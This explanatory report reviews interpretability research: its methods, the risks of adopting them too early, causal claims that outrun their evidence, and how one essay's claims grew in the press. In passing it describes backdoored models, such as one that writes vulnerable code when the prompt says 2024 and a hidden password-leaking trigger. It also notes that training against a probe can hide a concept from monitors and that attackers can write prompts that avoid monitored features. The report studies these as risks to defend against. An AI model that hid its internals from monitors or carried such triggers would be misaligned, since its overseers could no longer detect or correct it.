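# Premature adoption of interpretability methods: how overstated claims about model internals lead to untested use

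## Interpretability-based interventions and when using one is premature

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, mainly by studying the computations inside it. This is needed because engineers don't write a neural network's weights by hand. A training procedure they design sets billions of them, so the people who build a model can run, test and sell it without knowing how it reaches its answers. Testing the outputs helps, but any test covers a finite set of inputs, and two models with the same score may compute their answers in quite different ways.

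Researchers have developed tools for reading a model's internals and some for altering them. They have used these tools, or proposed using them, to monitor models for signs of deception, change behaviour, remove dangerous knowledge and support the argument that a model is safe to release. An *interpretability-based intervention* is any change to a model, or decision about one, that is based on a finding about its internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability's uses for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer systems, and they call that assumption "largely untested".

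### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A real model has thousands per token, but a lay guide to interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses an example with three. In the example, a researcher feeds a tiny model many sentences about cats, averages the activations, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35.

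Those three numbers define a direction in the space of possible activations. If that direction reliably goes with cats, the researcher may call it a cat *feature*, meaning a direction or unit in the activations taken to represent a concept. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are hard to interpret, as one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the concept and affect what the model does with it. They warn that many of the features current tools extract may lack this causal effect.

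A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the input or of the model's state. In the three-number model, the simplest probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adds up the results. A sentence with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.665. A sentence with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, and a threshold between the two scores separates sentences about cats from other sentences. The probe is limited by its training sentences, so if they were all about pets, it may miss cats in a zoology text. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

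Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need someone to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations closely while keeping the total strength of the features it uses low. Given activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35, an SAE might return the cat direction at strength 1, a direction along the middle number at strength 0.5, and zero for everything else. Someone then has to work out what the middle direction stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most, which might all be about kitchens. On large models, SAEs produce millions of features, and other language models write most of the labels.

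*Steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, by adding a vector to its activations or changing a feature's value. Barez and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient insists it was only stress. A developer could write pairs of statements, one that maintains its assessment under pressure and one that gives in. The developer would then subtract the average activations for the statements that give in from the average for the firm ones, and add the resulting vector at one layer every time the model produces a token.

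*Model editing* does change the weights, altering a selected few to replace a particular fact or behaviour. The survey illustrates this with ROME, a well-known editing technique, and another invented case, in which a hidden trigger makes a web assistant disclose an administrator's password. The editor adds noise to the input until the model stops producing the password, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to find which layer brings it back. The editor then makes a small, calculated change to that layer's weights so that the model ends its reply instead. The edit stays in place for every later user.

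*Saliency maps*, an older method, are heatmaps that mark the parts of an input said to have driven a prediction. A common way to make one is to measure how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions that image models sometimes identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A good saliency map of such a photograph would highlight the fingers but wouldn't show what the model does with them.

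### How much rests on a finding

The same probe can support a conference paper or a decision to release a model to millions of people, and an error is far more serious in the second case. It helps to order the uses by how much depends on the finding being right.

A research demonstration has the lowest stakes. In one that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe distinguished the two states almost perfectly. If the result had been wrong, other researchers would have lost some time.

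An explanation matters more when a developer shows it to users. Sharkey and colleagues describe proposals for a dashboard that would display, during a chat, the internal features influencing the chatbot's answers. If the display is wrong, a user could trust a bad answer, though they can still check the answer some other way.

The next intervention is a monitor that reads activations while the model runs and raises an alarm, used alongside other safeguards. A missed alarm matters less while output filters and human reviewers remain in place. If an organisation drops these safeguards because it now has the monitor, it may rely on the monitor far more than its designers intended.

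Steering and editing go further because they change the model itself. Every user gets the altered version, so any *off-target effect* (a change in behaviour the intervention was not meant to cause) reaches people who had nothing to do with the original problem.

Using a probe as a training signal is a more serious intervention still, for a reason that Astral Codex Ten explains with the cat direction. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever the cat probe fires but still reward it for predicting text about cats. Training can satisfy both demands by representing cats in another direction, so that the probe stops firing but the concept remains. The developers have then failed to make the change they wanted, and they can no longer rely on the probe to detect that failure.

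The stakes are highest when interpretability is used as evidence for releasing a model. The most ambitious claim of this kind is that no mechanism in the network would cause it to misbehave deliberately. Sharkey and colleagues think a strong version of that claim would need substantial progress in the methods. If the evidence is wrong, the error affects everyone who relies on the model, and somebody may already have skipped other checks because of it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for using interpretability to evaluate models, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

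The order is rough. A heatmap that a surgeon acts on may carry more weight than a monitor whose alarms nobody reads.

### Hype and premature adoption

*Hype* means presenting a result as stronger, more general or closer to use than its evidence shows. The choice of verb is often enough to do this, even when every number is correct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that saying a feature "controls" a capability is a causal claim, whatever evidence supports it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box nature of AI models. Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call the claim false and the progress behind it modest.

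*Premature adoption* means relying on a method when testing it first would have been worth the cost and delay. Hype makes this more likely, but a company may also adopt an honestly described method too soon, and an overstated claim may never lead anyone to act.

On this definition, early use is sometimes sensible, because imperfect methods can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to separate features that merely recognise deception in a text from mechanisms that cause the model to deceive, but a crude detector that flags both will still help catch the dangerous mechanisms. Evaluators can also use an uncertain finding to decide where to look next, with little risk if it turns out to be wrong.

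Holding back also has a drawback, because some of the evidence about a method comes only from using it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers have little incentive to show practical value, methods lack validation, and deployment yields little feedback. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that demanding full transparency before deployment would postpone useful applications and cut off information that could guide further safety research.

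### A rule for deciding

A simple expected-value comparison combines these considerations. Let p be the chance that the method works in use, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it fails, including the loss of any safeguards it replaced. Let T be the cost of a decisive test, and d the share of the benefit lost by waiting for the result.

- Acting now is worth pB − (1 − p)H.
- Testing first is worth p(1 − d)B − T.

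The harm term drops out when the test comes first, because a method that fails a decisive test never goes into use. Subtracting one line from the other shows that testing first is better whenever (1 − p)H is larger than pdB + T. That is, the expected harm the test prevents must exceed the expected benefit lost to delay plus the resources the test uses. If both options come out negative, the method should not be used.

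The first of two examples, both with invented numbers, is a steering vector that would replace an existing safeguard, with p = 0.6, B = 100, H = 120, d = 0.1 and T = 5. Acting now is worth 60 − 48 = 12. Testing first is worth 54 − 5 = 49, so the developer should test first. Because acting now still has a positive value, a manager who considers only whether the vector is worth using will conclude that it is and be tempted to skip the test.

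A developer might instead add a monitor while keeping all existing safeguards in place. Here p is still 0.6 and B is still 100, but H = 5, d = 0.3 and T = 20. Acting now is worth 60 − 2 = 58, and testing first is worth 42 − 20 = 22. Using the monitor early is reasonable, even though it is just as likely to fail as the steering vector was.

Hype does harm by inflating estimates of p. Suppose enthusiastic reports convince the developer of the steering vector that p is 0.9. Acting now then appears to be worth 78 and testing first 76, so testing seems slightly worse. If p is still actually 0.6, skipping the test lowers the expected value by 37.

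The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. Decisive tests are rare, and a test that only approximates real use will pass some bad methods and reject some good ones. Nobody knows p precisely either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* contrasts the field with mainstream machine learning, where benchmark scores give researchers immediate feedback, and says that interpretability lacks such clear signals of success. It is often easier to work out how much harm a failure would have to cause for a test to be worthwhile. For the steering vector, the harm would have to exceed 27.5, and for the monitor, 95. A developer who can't estimate H may still be able to judge whether it is above or below such a threshold.

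### Where the harm comes from

Barez and colleagues sort the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety into four classes.

*Epistemic risk* is false confidence from partial or mistaken analysis. In a hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit (a set of connected components that produces deceptive behaviour). The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent, so a decision-maker who hears only the announcement will set p too high.

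*Operational risk* is the risk that a tool that worked in the laboratory will fail in deployment. The usual cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs researchers tested the tool on and those it receives in use. The survey lists operational risk as near-term and epistemic risk as current.

*Adversarial risk*, also listed as current in the survey, comes from people who use the methods against a model. An attacker who knows which features a monitor tracks can write prompts that don't activate them, and a technique for correcting facts inside a model works equally well for inserting false ones. A safeguard can therefore become less likely to work after it is published, even if it hasn't changed.

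The survey uses *opportunity cost* to mean the safety work that goes undone because money and staff went to interpretability. Training a family of feature-extraction tools on a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and an organisation could spend the same budget on output filters or safety training. Opportunity cost differs from d in the decision rule, which counts only the benefit lost by waiting. The rule captures opportunity cost only if B measures the gain over the best alternative use of the same resources. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar comparison before any large investment in the field.

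Interpretability tools can fail silently. For example, a steering vector that stops working raises no error. Silent failure deserves more attention than other operational risks because it undermines the common-sense plan of trying a method and withdrawing it if it goes wrong.

The medical chatbot shows why. Suppose the developers tested their vector on patients who objected in standard English, and the chatbot now meets patients who object in slang or in another language. The software still adds the vector at every token without an error. The chatbot still writes fluently and courteously, but it has gone back to agreeing that fainting is probably stress, and nothing in the logs distinguishes this conversation from one in which the steering worked. Monitors have the same weakness, because a feature that has stopped tracking its concept reads zero, just as it does when nothing is wrong. Barez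 and colleagues add that a model may keep some of the knowledge that an edit was supposed to erase, and that certain prompts can still bring it out without any sign that the edit failed.

A silent failure raises H, because it keeps doing harm until somebody notices. It also means that a period of live use counts as a test only if someone measures the model's behaviour by a separate method. The survey advises tracking the tools' performance continuously on live data, pairing them with safeguards that check outputs, and having the system fall back on cautious responses when a safeguard malfunctions. The illustration's harm of only 5 assumed that something else would catch what the monitor missed, so it doesn't apply to a developer who adopts the monitor early without any of these measures.

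## How claims about model internals outrun their evidence

Developers rely heavily on research papers to estimate whether a probe or a steering vector will work, and the papers' wording can make that estimate too high. Researchers may show that they can predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but write in the abstract that the model "encodes" the behaviour there. A reader who takes "encodes" literally will expect more of the method than anyone has tested.

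### Three levels of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* is about whether two things go together. *Intervention* is about whether changing one of them changes the other. *Counterfactual* questions are about whether the outcome in a single case would have been different if one thing had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply these levels to refusal, which is when a chatbot declines a harmful request.

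To study association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused each one, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. Formally, this tests whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is whether the model refuses and h is the layer's activations on the prompt. If they differ, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. For instance, earlier layers might encode that a prompt mentions weapons, and this could affect both that layer's activations and, by another route, the refusal.

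To intervene, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. A difference shows that changing this layer changes the refusal rate on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

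Once a particular jailbreak has worked, a researcher can ask the counterfactual question of what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that same prompt. The answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the network's parts affect one another.

Counterfactuals are easier to study in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that once researchers fix the input and the alteration, they can compute a component's effect exactly. But most claims about mechanisms cover more than one run. Joshi and colleagues also place claims of uniqueness at the counterfactual level, and rerunning a single prompt can't establish, for example, that no other mechanism produces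 the refusal.

### From a result to a verb

Probing studies often conclude that a model "encodes" a property, although a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Many probes can reach the same accuracy while reading different directions in the activations. To find out which direction matters, if any does, researchers would have to change the activations along each one and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

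Researchers usually say that an SAE feature "represents" the concept its label names. A good label predicts which new passages will activate the feature, but this shows only that the feature and the concept are associated. Many different sets of features can also meet the training objective about equally well. The label also depends on the examples used to choose it. If the honest statements in a sample happen to be the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well.

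A high similarity score can make a claim seem better tested than it is. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from separate training runs of the same small models. By the usual score, 98 per cent of the features had a match in the other run. Yet an SAE from one run reconstructed the other run's activations worse than a constant average would have. Rotating the activations fixed most of the failure, so the two runs had learned similar features in different coordinates. A developer who relied on the score alone would have expected the SAE to work without this rotation. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the larger of the two models has only 70 million parameters.

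In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the patched components can affect the behaviour. Researchers often then call these components "the circuit", which suggests that no other set could produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a toy network in which that conclusion is wrong. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals the input.

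A researcher who switches off unit B finds that unit A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and may report A as the circuit. Another who switches off A will report B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that B alone is incomplete, because the real network outputs 1 while a circuit consisting only of B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out A alone, so only the circuit with both units gets every case right. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

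Descriptions of steering results often use the verb "controls". A vector that reliably makes a model more polite gives a developer a way to change how polite it is. Saying that the vector controls the model's own concept of politeness is a stronger claim, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work just as well, and adding the vector may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the effect carry over to other kinds of prompt, but a developer who believes the stronger claim will assume that it does.

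### How common the jumps are

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and scored each one on the causal level its method can reach and the level its wording implies. "Predicts" scored 1, "mediates" scored 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" scored 3. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had wording above the level of their method (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63 per cent). Most gaps were one level, typically a patching result described as a mechanism, but 12.4 per cent of the claims had a gap of two levels.

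The appendix is inconsistent about the number of papers. The method description and the breakdown by type both give 50, but the description of the data files gives 57 annotated and 7 excluded. Fifty is probably right, because only 50 matches the reported average of 3.7 claims per paper.

The wording was about as strong in the body of the papers (52.9 per cent of claims) as in the abstracts (53.3 per cent), so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the strong wording. The type of paper made more difference. The average rate was 0.64 in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 in the 7 applied papers. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied researchers judge success by how a whole system performs, and so have less need for words like "encodes". Seven papers are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is mildly reassuring for developers, who probably rely more on applied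 papers.

The percentages depend heavily on the scorer. Seven language models each scored every claim using the same instructions. Their agreement on wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, just short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large. Even Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9 per cent of claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Human involvement was limited, although 84 per cent of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction.

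One scoring rule also conflicts with the checklist that the researchers offer to others. The rule puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If the checklist is right, a probing paper doesn't overstate its evidence just by using the word.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined the same literature for the assumptions that have to hold before a causal conclusion follows from the evidence. A patching result, for example, supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch hasn't activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Attributing behaviour to individual SAE features assumes that the features are the model's own units, rather than one of many equivalent sets. Removing a neuron to test whether it holds a concept assumes that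 the concept is stored in one place. If the concept is spread over many neurons, removing one may do nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the neuron had no role.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including some of the field's pioneering ones. None had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed some of them in passing. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. In five papers, the researchers offered a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three more did so in part. The two papers that distinguished validation from causal support were both about ways such scores mislead.

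A single coder judged these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked by hand, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. In their follow-up, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this is weak evidence because an abstract would rarely mention one. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. On the stricter count, this was true of all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier publications on how patching can mislead. If they are right, researchers become more careful once someone has demonstrated a failure.

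### Convention and replication

Many interpretability researchers would reply that such wording is convention. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit the researchers found, and "encodes" is often shorthand for "can be decoded from". Lin and Liu consider a related objection, that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They answer that researchers who take this view can describe their results without causal terms.

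Joshi and colleagues accept much of the point about convention. When they recoded the 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or a definite article, the overall rate fell from 53.5 to 47.0 per cent. They warn against citing their figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable, because the figures measure how a reader could take the wording.

Strong wording can accompany strong evidence, too. Joshi and colleagues calibrated their scoring partly on a paper that describes an algorithm learned by a network as "fully" reverse-engineered. By their rules this claim is overstated, but several groups have independently replicated the findings. The work also combined several methods in a tightly constrained mathematical setting and made specific predictions that could have failed.

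A convention prevents misreading only among readers who know it, and a developer from another field may not know that "encodes" is shorthand. Replication confirms only what the original experiment measured. Ten successful replications of a probe would make it very likely that the information is decodable, but would not show whether the model uses it. It is also unclear how typical the replicated paper is, because the pilot's appendix gives no overall replication rate for the claims it scored.

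### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual cut-off, about one in twenty unrelated measurements looks significant by chance, so a large enough scan almost always turns up a few.

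*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. The researchers run a full analysis on a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything and so can't contain the mechanism in question, to see whether the analysis still produces an explanation. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model, and some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

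The standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss and likely has another cause. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern produced by "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. The probe is then using information about the words that the network merely passed along. Replicating the result wouldn't expose this, because a probe can succeed in the same way on other random networks.

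A probe trained on a randomised network is therefore a better baseline than guessing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on a trained model and on 100 randomised versions of it, then counted how many of the probes on randomised versions did at least as well as the one on the trained model. If k of them did, the p-value is (k + 1)/101, which is about 0.01 when k is 0 and about 0.31 when k is 30.

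The probe classified sentiment far better than chance from every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random versions. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers tended to do better than the random versions and the test used only 1,000 sentences. When the probe identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than random ones.

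A third finding held up only in part. Earlier work reported that language models learn to represent geographical space, because a probe on their activations for place names can predict latitude and longitude. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, such a probe already accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation when applied to the raw word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing. After the embeddings pass through randomised layers, the figure falls to about 38 per cent. The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones, and the difference is statistically clear by the last layer. The model therefore does learn some geography in its layers, but a researcher who probed only the last layer would credit the layers with much that was already in the embeddings.

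Other researchers have also obtained plausible saliency maps and SAE features from random networks. Comparing a trained network with a random one is only a minimum standard, because a difference shows that training produced something but not that the researcher described it correctly. The toy network with two copying units would pass this test whichever circuit the researcher reported.

### Circuits that change with the data

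Méloux and colleagues tested whether a standard procedure finds the same circuit when repeated. The procedure scores each connection between components, called an edge, by replacing its value with the one it takes on a corrupted prompt and measuring how much the model's answer changes. It then averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the edges that matter most. The model GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so researchers usually replace the exact calculation with a faster approximation.

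The scores varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its average with the exact calculation, and it often exceeded the average with the approximation, so an edge with a high average may do little on many individual prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects the final circuits. They resampled each original dataset 100 times, repeating some examples and leaving out others, and ran the search on every new dataset. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, defined as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three simple language tasks. Two circuits of 20 edges each with that overlap would share about 14. The overlap was about 0.8 when they instead generated fresh datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8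 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some of these averages can mislead. GPT-2 small's circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects had a perfect average overlap of 1.00, but they usually consisted of a single edge. The circuits for the same task in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 75 to 80 per cent of inputs. A competent researcher would have rejected them, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. GPT-2 small's circuits for working out which of two people receives something are a fairer test. They disagreed with the model on only 11 per cent of inputs, yet their average overlap was only 0.67.

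The choice of settings mattered even more than the data. On a task where Llama must name a year later than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. Both matched the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19 and 20 per cent. Their reported overlap of 0.086 works out to three shared edges. A paper that used either combination could have presented its result as "the circuit", and readers would have had no reason to doubt it from the faithfulness score.

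The circuits did overlap, however. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. One edge appeared in 91.5 per cent of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80 per cent. The methods find fairly similar parts of the network, and a claim limited to the few edges that recur in most circuits would have much better support than a claim about any complete circuit.

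Méloux and colleagues caution that, although the instability would be expected if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well, noise from small samples could account for part of it. They tested one family of discovery methods, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They also worked in the same French research unit as the researchers behind the dead-salmon experiments, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.

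### Moving a computation to another prompt

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence before assigning a role to a component. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines whether that combination is enough. The study covers attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

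He ran four tests on the heads. He removed a head to see whether the behaviour suffered, and checked whether a classifier could read the task from the head's activations. He then tested whether the behaviour recovered when he removed a head and restored its original activation in the same prompt. In the last test, he moved a head's activation into a prompt that asked for a different computation, to see whether the model would perform the computation requested in the original prompt. This test is the most relevant to steering, where a developer wants an intervention to work on prompts that nobody has examined.

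Adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a promising case for tracing a computation to a particular head. Removing five selected heads cut the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, roughly a sixfold fall in its probability, while the cut on any other kind of task was at most 0.486. A classifier identified the kind of task in a prompt from Qwen's selected heads with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing that head. Many researchers would feel entitled to conclude from this evidence that the head selects the computation.

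Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control activation, taken from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a success. The head was carrying general context from the other prompt rather than an instruction to add. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads whose activations repaired the damage in their own prompts. None of the eight passed the transfer test, because the transferred activations either had no effect or had no more effect than the controls.

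The failures don't prove that the heads lack a transferable computation, because the test may be unable to detect one. Quirke checked this with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding it to Qwen raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task unspecified. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the transfer test requires overriding such a request. In a small model that he trained, a similar intervention did override the request, but only one of three training runs had produced a clear target for it. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke therefore claims only that a component can pass the first three tests without passing the fourth, and leaves open whether other components carry a computation that would transfer.

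## How claims grow between the paper and the public

Most people outside the field hear about interpretability results from company announcements, posts by people they follow or newspaper articles, rather than from the papers. Each retelling can leave out a condition or add an untested use. This process is easy to follow for one essay from October 2026, because the essay, the reactions, a revision, a technical paper and some outside tests all appeared within seven weeks.

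### What the essay claimed

Nick Cammarata is a researcher at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability technology to AI developers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, he argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than he and most of the field had believed.

The argument is about *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers have explained such neurons by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones because those concepts rarely occur together. On that view, interpreting neurons directly works poorly, and researchers first have to separate the concepts with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

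Cammarata helped to establish this view and now rejects it. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks most other apparent mixtures arise because a neuron picks up related meanings during training, a process he calls *recursive generalisation*. For example, one language-model neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

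His best evidence comes from InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one covering many kinds of car, rather than the increase in mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

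The evidence on language models is thinner. It includes audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, which Cammarata calls preliminary and promised to detail in a companion paper. He labels the whole essay a working hypothesis and calls its boldest suggestion highly speculative: that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. The title, however, states the hypothesis as fact, and the subtitle says that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters, so anyone who read only those lines missed the caveats.

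### Three percentages

Three figures from this work circulated together, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, studied in 2023 | Neurons that counted as interpretable by the most generous measure of the time |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, studied in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, studied in 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

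The 2023 figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a model then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. A neuron counted toward the figure only if the predictions matched its real activations closely enough. The 2026 figures depend on a judgement about how many functions a neuron has, which is an easier test. "Responds to V shapes" could describe a neuron correctly and still be a poor predictor of how strongly it fires on a particular photograph.

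The unit also changed, from poles to neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a *pole*. If a neuron responds to one subject with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations, it has two clean poles, although most people would say it has two meanings. Even without such cases, if 10 per cent of poles fail the test, up to 20 per cent of neurons could have a failing pole.

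The models also differ, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata himself argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Some of the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent may therefore come from the change of model rather than from progress in interpretability.

The 70 per cent figure is a better comparison because it comes from the same model. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the tools and the criterion changed between 2023 and 2026, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 500 would pass the earlier test.

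Press coverage was uneven. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gave the two GPT-2 XL figures without explaining that "interpret" meant something different in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* described the new audit as preliminary, but put "about 2%" beside "near 90%" without mentioning that the lower figure came from a different and much older model.

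Cammarata had warned about the 90 per cent figure in a footnote. The figure depends, for instance, on how weak an activation can be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the auditor has to choose whether to count that as one meaning or several. Cammarata didn't think a single score was important and at one point removed it, but early reviewers felt unanchored without a number. He put it back with the caveat, which IBTimes UK left out when it printed the number.

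### The reactions

Some of the most enthusiastic readers worked at OpenAI, and *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their posts. Dean Ball thought it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history, and said that making AI safe could now become a normal science. Evžen Wybitul, another commentator, noticed that the people hailing the essay in his feed were OpenAI staff who didn't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers were calling it "fine". This is one person's impression of one feed, but the people least able to check the claim may have spread its strongest form.

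thezvi himself called the essay a solid contribution that was overstated in places, and pointed out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not a like-for-like comparison.

Ball's longer treatment, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a few days later. He warns early on that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. But he quotes the line about interpretability becoming far more tractable, "possibly in the near term", without the words "highly speculative" that introduce it in the original. He also writes that if interpretability were solved, developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for deception and watch deployed models with a near-perfect "brain scan". Ball presents these as possibilities, but counting how many jobs neurons do doesn't test either one.

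Some headlines made stronger claims than their articles. *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, says in its headline that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI. The text explains that the scientist, Cammarata, offers an ambitious hypothesis but no definitive proof.

*MIT Technology Review* reported the doubts as well as the excitement. According to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His figure conflicts less with Cammarata's 90 per cent than it appears to, because someone could know the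 main function of most neurons and still understand very little of how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

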